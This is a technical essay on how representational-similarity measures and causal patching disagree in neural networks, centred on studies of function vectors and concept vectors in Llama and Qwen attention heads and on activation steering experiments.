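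Comparing each toy head with the concept alone gives 9/√82 ≈ 0.99 for head 1 and 1/√82 ≈ 0.11 for head 2. Comparing the heads with each other gives 18/82 ≈ 0.22. Yet the two heads contain the same information, because dividing head 1's first number by 3 and multiplying its second by 3 gives head 2's output exactly, so a linear regression from one to the other would fit perfectly.

| Measure | Head 1 | Head 2 |
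|---|---|---|
| Concept score from RSA | 0.87 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a linear probe without noise | 100% | 100% |
| Linear CKA with the concept | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Gain in the right answer's probability from patching | 0 | 0.38 |

RSA and CKA also tend to agree on real data. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the two measures' scores across brain regions correlated at r = 0.91. CKA gave more weight than RSA to regions where a few strong components dominated.

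Cloos and colleagues tested how misleading such scores can be by adjusting random noise to maximise its similarity to recordings from monkey brains. The CKA score could approach its maximum of 1 while a decoder still recovered less task information from the adjusted noise than from the recordings. CKA depends mostly on how well the dimensions with the most variance match, and the task information sometimes lay in dimensions with less variance. Angular Procrustes, which rotates one dataset to fit the other as closely as possible, captured these lower-variance dimensions much earlier. For the two toy heads, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance is 0.6, while CKA is 0.22. Cloos and colleagues found no threshold for a good score that worked across measures and datasets.

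### When a few dimensions dominate

Trained networks can develop the same imbalance as the toy heads. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs, and the network's final step read both features in the same way. But in the layer before that step, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Part of the reason is that networks usually learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

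This imbalance distorts RSA. In the experiments in Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard features even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy ones. The original experiments used Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to variance, but cosine similarity produced similar biases.

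Variation unrelated to the task can have the same effect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) simulates two systems whose decision signals are correlated and adds irrelevant fluctuations that both systems share. The RSA score soon levels off, because the shared fluctuations overshadow the decision signals.

In a language model, too, a structure can be clearest in layers where changing it has little effect on the output. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines how a model separates numbers with different digit counts, such as 9 and 10. The separation was clearest in layers 16 to 27, but patching along the category direction there changed the model's confidence by only 0.01 to 0.06. At layers 5 and 8, the same intervention changed it by up to 0.62.

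If researchers follow RSA with a causal test and patch only the features that RSA picks out, they can confirm that those features matter, but they won't find the ones RSA missed. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the others and make that feature look like the only cause.

### One function, many representations

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses how loosely function and representation are connected in a linear network with two layers of weights. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the similarities between hidden states can change completely.

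For example, a Q that divides the first number by 3 and multiplies the second by 3 turns toy head 1's output into toy head 2's. A model that read head 1's first number with a weight of 2/3 would give exactly the same answers as one that read head 2's first number with a weight of 2, even though the concept score would be 0.87 for head 1 and 0 for head 2.

Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its output. They then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits and rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. They could also add hidden units that, like head 1, have arbitrary inputs and no outgoing weights, so they change the similarity matrix but never the output.

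Two networks can represent the same function in opposite ways, even when the function is as simple as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One network could compute it by adding a unit for "only the first" and a unit for "only the second". Another could take a unit for "at least one" and subtract a unit for "both". In the first network, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical hidden states, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the farthest apart. In the second, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are identical, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the farthest apart. The other four pairs are equally far apart in both networks, so the rank correlation between the two distance tables is −1. Hermann and Lampinen make the same point with two XOR networks whose tables are negatively correlated.

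Training can still tie representations to the task despite this freedom. Braun and colleagues found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights does so, because it favours small hidden activations and small output weights. Solutions that minimise these have a unique similarity matrix, fixed by the training data. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs did not have this effect. The digit network, trained from small initial weights, also had a similarity matrix that reflected the digit classes before extra units were added. Adding units without outgoing weights left its accuracy unchanged at first but made it more vulnerable to noise in the weights. Braun and colleagues conclude that RSA reliably reflects function only when some constraint fixes the similarity matrix.

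*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a more optimistic result for two networks that solve the same task and whose hidden states match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers. If the task is hard enough, individual units in the earlier layer must match as well. The guaranteed share of matching units is m/d, where m is the number of units the task forces the layer to use and d is the layer's width. If a task needs 100 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 10% of the layer's units must match. The guarantee covers only units that later layers use, so it does not rule out a head like head 1. Large language models have much more capacity than any single word relation requires, so neither theory settles how often their concept scores and causal effects will diverge.

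### A decision signal in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists have met a similar problem in brains. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and to answer with an eye movement. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose activity builds up as a decision forms. They then measured choice probability, which is how closely a neuron's activity follows the monkey's choice when the pattern is the same. Chance is 0.5, and the average was 0.70 in LIP but only 0.54 in MT.

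They then silenced each area with a drug and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%, while silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. Silencing LIP did affect behaviour in another task, where the monkeys freely chose between two targets and picked the one on the affected side less often. LIP activity correlated more strongly with the motion decision, but the decision depended far more on MT.

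Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, challenged the idea that LIP has no causal role. They silenced about 1.5 times as much of it as the earlier study had, in four monkeys, and analyzed the first 100 trials separately. All four monkeys became biased against choices on the affected side. In most sessions the bias had almost disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent. It also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received the same drug as in the earlier study. They conclude that other neurons had compensated, and that an inactivation with no effect on behavior cannot rule out a causal role. Backup heads in a language model can also compensate, within a single run, even though a model with fixed weights cannot relearn a task over hundreds of trials.

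## Word relations in Llama and Qwen: two nearly separate sets of heads

Katz and colleagues found that, in monkeys, the brain area whose activity followed a decision most closely was not the one the decision depended on most. In March 2025, Opiełka and colleagues reported a similar split among attention heads in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. They presented a larger study of four models in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

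### The first study

In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues started with function vectors. Following Todd and colleagues, they ranked heads by average indirect effect (AIE) on ten of the datasets from Todd and colleagues' work, and kept the top 20 in the smaller model and the top 100 in the larger one. They then summed these heads' outputs on prompts about antonyms, categories ("table → furniture") and translation. Each concept had two open-ended versions in different languages and one multiple-choice version.

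The function vector for "antonym" stayed much the same between the two languages. But the multiple-choice prompts formed a separate group, in which the vectors for antonym and category questions were similar. The function vector therefore did not encode only "antonym".

Patching may have missed the invariant heads because it used prompts in only one format. To check, Opiełka and colleagues scored every head on antonyms in English, in French and as multiple choice, then compared the ranking by average score with the ranking from the English prompts alone. The top 100 heads overlapped by 89%, so adding formats hardly changed which heads counted as causal. Some overlap is expected, though, because the English prompts also supplied a third of the combined score. A format in which no single head has much effect would also barely change the average.

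RSA identified other heads, and many of those with high concept scores had low causal scores. Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the three heads with the highest concept scores to make a concept vector. For the same concept, these vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The best single head had a concept score of 0.75, close to the maximum of about 0.82 for three equally common concepts.

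They concluded that this latent information "plays only a small role in next-token prediction". This claim goes further than the patching results support, because patching can miss heads that matter only in combination.

The concept vectors could also match the right concept when the model answered incorrectly, as it did on 132 of 300 open-ended prompts. Opiełka and colleagues regard the heads as detectors whose output later layers may or may not use. But five examples can show that the task is antonyms while the model still can't produce the opposite of a particular word. The model may also give a reasonable opposite that differs from the listed answer, as the researchers acknowledge. In both cases, the model could be using the concept and failing at a later step.

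Accuracy and concept scores rose together as the number of examples in the prompt increased from one to five, then levelled off. In the larger model, the concept vectors grouped prompts by surface features when there was one example and began to group them by concept when there were two. This would be expected if the model needed the concept to answer, but extra examples could also improve accuracy and concept scores separately.

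### "Previous" and "next"

The same search found almost nothing for two other concepts, "previous" and "next". No head scored above 0.16, although the ceiling for two concepts is about 0.87. Some prompts used familiar lists ("Tuesday → Monday"). Others showed a row of letters or words with dots and an asterisk, such as ". a c . * b . d", where the answer for "previous" is the nearest letter before the asterisk, "c". Yet the 70B model answered 98% of the list prompts and 62% of the asterisk prompts correctly.

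A model can therefore do well at a task without any head that encodes the concept in the same way across its forms. Opiełka and colleagues allow that the encoding might be nonlinear, in which case cosine similarity could miss it. The forms also draw on different information, since naming the day before Tuesday depends on a memorised order and finding the letter before an asterisk depends on position. A model may have no reason to compute the two in the same way, even though English uses "previous" for both.

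Opiełka and colleagues link the missing representation to poor generalisation. They gave the 70B model letter-string puzzles, which show an alphabet and one example such as "abc → abd" and ask for the same change to other letters. The model solved 7 of 20 puzzles with the normal alphabet, 2 of 20 with a slightly shuffled one and none with heavily shuffled ones. This pattern is consistent with the model having memorised the alphabet without learning a general concept of "next". But the samples are small, and because the model solved only about a third of the ordinary puzzles, some of its failures may have other causes.

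### Seven relations, and what multiple choice changes

The 2026 study covered seven word relations: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. It left out "previous" and "next". Opiełka and colleagues presented each relation in three formats (open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice) and ran all 1,050 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. This time the AIE covered every format. For Qwen 72B, they excluded two sets of category prompts with abnormally high patching effects; excluding them did not change the top five heads.

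Much of the result depends on the multiple-choice prompts. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones, picked at random from the answers to other questions about the same relation. In one antonym question, the options for "spherical" are "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy". A model could choose "flat" because it is the only option to do with shape, without detecting that the examples are opposites. Including "round" among the options would have blocked this shortcut. The same shortcut would often work for synonyms, categories and plurals.

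So the multiple-choice format may change the task as well as its presentation. If a model answers all seven kinds of question by looking for the related word, its causal heads would probably do much the same thing on all of them. Opiełka and colleagues also used three examples in the multiple-choice prompts, instead of the five in the open-ended ones, to save computation.

### Nearly orthogonal function vectors

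For Llama 70B, Opiełka and colleagues summed the outputs of the top five heads from each ranking and compared the resulting vectors across all prompts. Function vectors from the same type of format had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept but also reflected format, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.55 between those from the same type of format.

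The other three models showed a similar difference. Concept vectors had higher concept scores and lower question-type scores than function vectors in every model, for each number of heads. However, the similarity matrices for Llama 8B and Qwen 7B use only one head from each ranking, and those for Qwen 72B use only two.

One possible cause is that open-ended prompts call for a word and multiple-choice prompts call for a letter. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in Llama 70B by removing the letters and having the model reply with the chosen word. The function vectors for multiple-choice prompts still formed a separate group, so the switch from words to letters cannot be the main cause. The model still had to select from a list in the prompt, and that difference could be the cause.

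They also looked for an invariant part within the function vectors. They ranked the heads by AIE separately for each format, and three heads appeared in all three top-ten lists. Six of the top ten for multiple choice appeared in neither of the other lists. This does not fit well with the 89% overlap in the first study, but the combined score used there could hide such differences.

The three common heads grouped multiple-choice prompts by concept more clearly than the six heads specific to multiple choice did. But their outputs for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They add that any more abstract representation in these heads "is not linearly accessible in a format-invariant way".

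That last step does not follow from the cosines. Suppose that every function vector has length 1 and combines one direction for its format with another for its concept:

v = √0.9 × (format direction) + √0.1 × (concept direction)

Let all these directions be at right angles to one another. The cosine similarities are then:

| Pair of prompts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Same format, different concept | 0.9 |
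| Same concept, different format | 0.1 |
| Different concept, different format | 0 |

The first value matches the measured 0.90, and the second corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly orthogonal. Yet the concept direction is the same in every format, and a linear probe could read it from any of them. The large format component masks it in the cosine similarity, as it did for the second toy head in the comparison of RSA with probes.

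A direct test would be to subtract each format's average vector and compare what remains. Another would be to train a probe on open-ended prompts and apply it to multiple-choice ones. The evidence shows that format dominates the function vectors, but until one of these tests gives a negative result, they could also contain a small invariant part.

Opiełka and colleagues also report that function vectors and concept vectors are orthogonal, even within one format, and suggest that the two occupy separate subspaces. The orthogonality is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because the 70B model's residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Sums of outputs from different heads could easily be orthogonal even if their separation serves no function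 in the model.

### Other changes of prompt

Causal heads also change when a prompt describes a task instead of demonstrating it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They averaged each head's output over instructed prompts, patched that average into prompts where uninformative text replaced the instruction, and ranked the heads by effect. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50%.

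The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had only seven heads in common in the Llama 3.2 3B models and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Both lists came from patching, so the low overlap reflects the change of prompt and the uninformative baseline that went with it, not a difference between patching and RSA.

One set was more specialised than the other. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt, instructions or demonstrations, and recording their outputs with the other. In most comparisons, vectors from heads chosen with instructions and recorded on demonstrations worked better than the reverse. They infer that the heads for following instructions also play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads for learning from examples are less useful with instructions.

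Smaller changes in wording seem to matter much less. Nadaf extracted steering vectors with eight templates per task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tried each vector on the other templates. In Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vectors were 73.8% accurate on their own template and 74.4% on the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Transfer between styles of template was no worse than transfer within a style.

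Transfer is easier between these templates than between the three formats of Opiełka and colleagues, because each template contains a word such as "antonym" that names the task, and none is multiple choice. Nadaf's vectors also don't come from selected heads. Once the task was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors added at most 1.1 percentage points to the explained variance in transfer. Two dissimilar vectors can work equally well, so near-orthogonality alone does not show that two function vectors have different effects.

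### Counting the shared heads

To measure how much the two sets of heads overlap, Opiełka and colleagues took the top K heads by AIE and the top K by concept score, for several values of K, and counted how many heads were in both.

The overlap expected by chance depends on how many heads a model has. Llama 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total, and Llama 70B has 80 layers of 64, or 5,120. According to figures in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen 7B has 28 layers of 28 heads, or 784, and Qwen 72B has 5,120 heads. Two random sets of K heads from a model with N heads share K²/N heads on average. The table gives the observed overlap, with the chance value in brackets.

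| Model | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (0.02) | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 (0.005) | 0 (0.08) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 (0.03) | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 (0.005) | 1 (0.08) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

The zeros at K = 5 are weak evidence about whether the rankings are related. Two random sets of five heads would have no head in common 99.5% of the time in a model with 5,120 heads, and about 97% of the time even in Qwen 7B. The zeros do refute the idea that the two methods pick out the same few heads, since none of the five heads with the largest effects is among the five that best encode the concept. They cannot show that the two sets overlap less than they would by chance.

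For larger K, Opiełka and colleagues test the overlap with the hypergeometric distribution, which describes how many members two random sets share. The probability of at least x shared heads is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(K, t) × C(N − K, K − t) / C(N, K), summed from t = x to K

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the counts in the table, this gives:

| Model | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 |
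|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 0.39 | 0.013 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.075 | 0.012 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

At K = 100, the two sets of heads are largely different, since between 61% and 94% of each top 100 is missing from the other. They are still related, because they share more heads than chance predicts in all four models, about three times as many in Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 7B and nearly seven times as many in Qwen 72B. The evidence is weakest for Llama 70B, the model behind most of the detailed results on geometry.

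Opiełka and colleagues' conference poster describes abstract representations as "mechanistically separate from causal representations". In the abstract of the published paper, they more cautiously call the two sets of heads "largely distinct", which fits the counts better.

Some or all of the excess overlap may arise because both kinds of head tend to lie in similar layers, while the test treats every head in the model as equally likely to be chosen. If both top-100 lists in Llama 70B were drawn at random from the same 26 of its 80 layers, they would share six heads on average, which is the number observed. Random draws would also match the observed overlap if they came from about 11 of 32 layers in Llama 8B, 9 of 28 in Qwen 7B and 12 of 80 in Qwen 72B. A better test would draw random heads with the same distribution over layers as the real ones.

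Comparing models of different sizes at the same K can also mislead, because the top 100 heads are almost 10% of Llama 8B but only 2% of Llama 70B. At the top 2%, the two sets share 1 head of 20 in the smaller model and 6 of 100 in the larger one, so the separation is about equally strong. In Qwen, the sets share 4 of the top 20 heads in the small model (2.6% of its heads) and 13 of the top 100 in the large one (2%). These overlaps of 5% to 20% are not far from the overlap of up to 15% that Yin and Steinhardt found between function-vector heads and induction heads.

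The choice of K also matters because most heads have an AIE close to zero. A list of 100 therefore probably includes many heads whose individual effects are tiny and whose order could depend on noise. The shared heads at K = 100 may have high concept scores but negligible causal effects. Each shared head's two scores would show whether any of them both encodes the concept clearly and changes the answer substantially.

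The overlap of one head in 20 can be compared with a result from Davidson and colleagues, whose two causal rankings for Llama 8B shared four heads of 20 when only the form of the prompt and its baseline changed. The tasks differ between the studies, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But a small overlap can arise even when both rankings are causal, so it is important to know what else differed between the causal and representational rankings.

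### Different methods, and different targets

The two rankings use different criteria as well as different methods. A head's concept score is higher when its representations are similar across formats. Encoding the format too does not lower a head's AIE, and each patch in the main experiment stays within one format. The low overlap might therefore reflect a difference between invariant and format-specific heads, which would exist even if both rankings came from RSA.

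A fair comparison would vary the two things separately:

| | Within one format | Across formats |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the answer | Ordinary patching | Cross-format patching |
| Similarity by concept | RSA on one format at a time | RSA on all formats together |

The main result compares the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both method and target. There is some evidence that the target matters, since the common function-vector heads group prompts by concept when the comparison includes only multiple-choice prompts.

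Opiełka and colleagues reply with cross-format patching, which fills the top-right cell. In Llama 70B, they took head outputs from clean prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another, for all six combinations. The table gives the largest AIE of any head and how many of the top five heads were among the original five function-vector heads or the five concept-vector heads.

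| Source of the output | Corrupted prompt | Largest AIE | Function-vector heads | Concept-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
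| French open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

This answers the objection well when the corrupted prompt is open-ended. Three or four of the five function-vector heads reappear even though the inserted output comes from another format. One of them, head 18 in layer 31, is in the top five for all six combinations. Both rankings now involve a change of format and their leading heads still differ, so patching with a single format cannot explain why the concept-vector heads were not among the strongest causes.

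The result also complicates the view that function vectors are tied to a format. The head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right English word by an average of 23 percentage points, even though the function vectors of the two formats are nearly orthogonal. The part of the output that is effective in both formats could be the small invariant concept direction in the example above, or a more general signal to follow the pattern in the prompt. Inserting the head's multiple-choice output for plurals into a corrupted antonym prompt would help distinguish these explanations, because only the general signal should still raise the probability of the right word.

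Patching into multiple-choice prompts is much less informative. No head raised the probability of the right answer by more than about two percentage points, and a ranking of such small effects may be mostly noise. Only one or two of the function-vector heads reappeared. The experiment barely identifies a causal mechanism for multiple choice, although Opiełka and colleagues call function vectors "the primary causal mechanism for the task across all formats".

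The effects could be this small for two ordinary reasons. A head that promotes the word "flat" does not automatically promote the letter "b", so some later component must match the word to its option. And if the model can find the related word among random alternatives, corrupting the examples may do little damage, which leaves little for a patch to restore. We can't infer much from either possibility about whether the model uses an abstract representation of the relation.

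The column of zeros calls for the same caution as the zeros at K = 5, because with sets this small, a concept-vector head that ranked sixth every time would not appear in the table. The zeros rule out a leading role for these heads when researchers patch them one at a time at the last token. The heads could still have smaller effects, and several of them could work together or serve as backups.

Running RSA on one format at a time would complete the comparison. Researchers could rank all heads by concept score on open-ended English prompts alone and count how many of the top function-vector heads also rank near the top. A large overlap would mean that function-vector heads encode the concept well and differ from concept-vector heads mainly in how much they depend on format. A small overlap would be stronger evidence that some heads encode a concept clearly while others act on it, even within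 a single format.

The concept score also favours heads that encode all seven relations at once, a limit that Opiełka and colleagues point out. A head could write one vector for every antonym prompt, in any format, and a second, unrelated vector for every other prompt. It would be a perfectly invariant antonym detector, but because it would not distinguish the other six relations from one another, its concept score would be only about 0.23, when the ceiling is 0.60. Such a head would probably rank too low to count as both causal and invariant. Scoring each relation separately would find it, and patching on antonyms alone would show whether it changes the answer.

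## Adding the two kinds of vector to a running model

Patching heads one at a time, at their normal strength, did not place any concept-vector head among the strongest causes. Opiełka and colleagues also tested the concept-vector heads together, at ten or more times that strength, by adding concept vectors to the residual stream while a model was answering. This changed the answer, sometimes almost as much as adding function vectors did.

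### A prompt with two tasks

Each test prompt gives examples of two tasks, then a final word to which either task could apply. For example, "hot → cold, big → small, wet → dry, dog → chien, house → maison, salty →" gives three antonyms and then two French translations, so the model could continue with "sweet" or with "salé", the French for "salty". The second task is always translation into French, and the models tend to continue with it. Steering is meant to make them perform the first task instead.

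Opiełka and colleagues build the steering vectors from other prompts, each of which shows a single task in one format. For each relation and format, they sum the selected heads' average outputs over 50 prompts. Antonyms therefore have three function vectors and three concept vectors, from English open-ended, French open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Only the English open-ended ones match the format of the test. They then add one of these vectors to the stream at the last token:

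hₗ ← hₗ + αv

Here v is the vector, α is a multiplier and l is the layer where they add it. They measure the change in the probability of y, the English answer to the first task, and average it over 100 prompts per relation:

ΔP = P_after(y) − P_before(y)

They chose the settings by trying up to 50 heads and multipliers from 1 to 15 on antonym prompts and keeping the combination with the largest average effect across formats.

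| Best setting | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads per vector | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiplier α | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The best multiplier for Qwen 72B was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have worked better. They list one setting per model for both kinds of vector, which may put function vectors at a disadvantage. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors worked best with a multiplier of 10 and function vectors with a multiplier of 1. Their function vector for Llama 70B in that study also combined 100 heads instead of five. Using the same multiplier for both vectors also does not make them equally long.

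### Six vectors for "salty"

When the query is "salty", Llama 70B assigns 49% probability to "sa", the first piece of "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the two tokens whose probabilities each antonym vector raised most, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
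| French open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The French function vector therefore carried the antonym relation and also pushed the model to answer in French. The multiple-choice function vector mainly reproduced the format, in which every answer starts with an opening bracket. The measurement covers only the next token, so it cannot show whether that vector would also have affected the word after the bracket.

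All three concept vectors favoured "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues call this contrast equivariance and invariance. The effect of a function vector changes with the format of its source prompts, while the effect of a concept vector stays much the same. ΔP counts only the English answer, not a French antonym. That is appropriate in a test of independence from format, but a function vector with a low score may still encode the concept.

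### Larger effects and steadier ones

Across the seven relations and four models, function vectors taken from English open-ended prompts usually had a larger effect than concept vectors. Their effect often shrank when they were taken from French prompts, and even more often with multiple-choice prompts, although it persisted for some relations and models. The effects of concept vectors were smaller but more often stayed positive in all three formats.

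The prompts in the 2025 study mixed ten examples of the two tasks in random order. Concept vectors from French prompts worked better than the corresponding function vectors, but both kinds of vector from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The later study used different methods to choose the heads, layer and multiplier, so it is hard to say why multiple-choice concept vectors worked only there.

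To measure consistency, Opiełka and colleagues compared the model's predictions after steering with an English vector and after steering with one from another format. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

D = Σₓ p(x | v_other) log [p(x | v_other) / p(x | v_English)]

The sum runs over every possible next token x. They averaged the divergence over prompts and over the five layers where the English vector worked best. This average was lower for concept vectors in all four models, and the difference was larger for multiple choice than for French.

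They present this divergence as a measure of consistency that does not depend on the size of the effect, but a weak vector can score well because it changes little. Suppose the right word starts with a probability of 2%, and treat all other words as a single alternative. A strong vector raises it to 80% when taken from English prompts and to 60% when taken from French ones, so it keeps about three quarters of its effect. A weak vector raises it to 10% and 5%, so it keeps only about three eighths. Yet the weak vector scores better, with a divergence of 0.017 against 0.105 for the strong one. This could explain some of the advantage of concept vectors, but it cannot explain the "salty" example, where their effects were large in every format.

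Opiełka and colleagues also measured how much each vector raised the French translation, the answer to the competing task. In the two larger models, function vectors from French prompts raised it substantially, while concept vectors had almost no effect on it. Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French translation nearly as much as those from French prompts. Function vectors therefore seem to carry a general signal to answer in a foreign language, and the test prompt then determines which language.

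All the antonym examples in these test prompts were in English, so a concept vector might have encoded "English antonym". To check, Opiełka and colleagues wrote test prompts with Spanish antonyms followed by translations from Spanish into English. The antonym of "vivo" ("alive"), for example, is "muerto" ("dead"). Both kinds of vector had weaker effects than before, but concept vectors from English prompts still pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym. This is good evidence that concept vectors do not specify the language of the answer. The model appears to take the relation partly from the vector and the language from the prompt.

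### When the prompt has no examples

Adding concept vectors has very little effect when the model sees only a query. In the 2025 study, Llama 8B answered correctly about 50% of the time with function vectors and 14% with concept vectors. Llama 70B answered correctly 58% of the time with function vectors and 2% with concept vectors. The 2026 study also found that concept vectors had almost no effect in this setting.

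Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. The results also fit a less specific explanation, that the concept vector merely weakens translation. The interleaved prompt offers two tasks, so weakening translation would leave the antonym as the natural alternative. In a prompt without examples, it would do nothing useful. Adding the concept vector for plurals to the antonym prompt would help separate the two explanations. If that vector boosted "sweet" just as much, the antonym content of the original vector could not be responsible.

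### What a tenfold push can show

Successful steering with a concept vector shows that later layers respond to that direction when it is strong enough. The heads may not normally write it strongly enough to affect those layers, so the steering results do not establish the conclusion that Opiełka and colleagues drew from them in 2025, that models use the information in concept vectors.

In the "salty" example, the English concept vector raised "sweet" from 2% to 51%, adding about 3.9 to its logit relative to the alternatives. If the change in logit is proportional to the vector's strength, the same vector without the multiplier of ten would add 0.39 and raise "sweet" only from 2% to about 3%. The five heads would each account for less than 0.2 percentage points on average. Heads like these would look almost irrelevant in a ranking by AIE, yet together they could reverse the answer at ten times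 their normal strength. The same calculation for the English function vector also gives a gain of about one point, so steering at this strength cannot show which heads contribute more in an ordinary run.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured the size of the function vectors they added during steering. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate into Spanish, using prompts with shuffled example answers. The multipliers that worked were 15 and 10, the same values Opiełka and colleagues used. At the layer where Shih and colleagues added them, the added vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in activations between a shuffled prompt and a correct one. Adding vectors this large can take activations far outside their natural range.

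The experiment compared three interventions with a reference intervention that replaced the last token's stream with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each effect as a fraction of the reference effect.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |
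| The model's own stream from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |

In Qwen, dividing the full-strength effect by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the effect of the smaller vector. In Llama, dividing by 26 gives 0.032, about twice the measured value. Assuming a roughly proportional response is therefore realistic, though it may overstate the effect at natural size.

Shih and colleagues also added other vectors of the same length. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task had much effect. In Qwen, the function vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one, while a random direction was much weaker. They conclude that successful steering need not recreate the state the model normally reaches. Their evidence covers one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there, and they did not test concept vectors. Correcting the last token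 at a single early layer may also fail because later heads still attend to the shuffled examples.

Stronger evidence that a model uses a piece of information comes from changing it and checking whether later steps use the new value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed part of the model's internal representation of the state without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random directions. The Spanish variant provides some evidence of this kind, because the effect of an English antonym vector changed appropriately with the language of the prompt, but it still relied on an enlarged vector.

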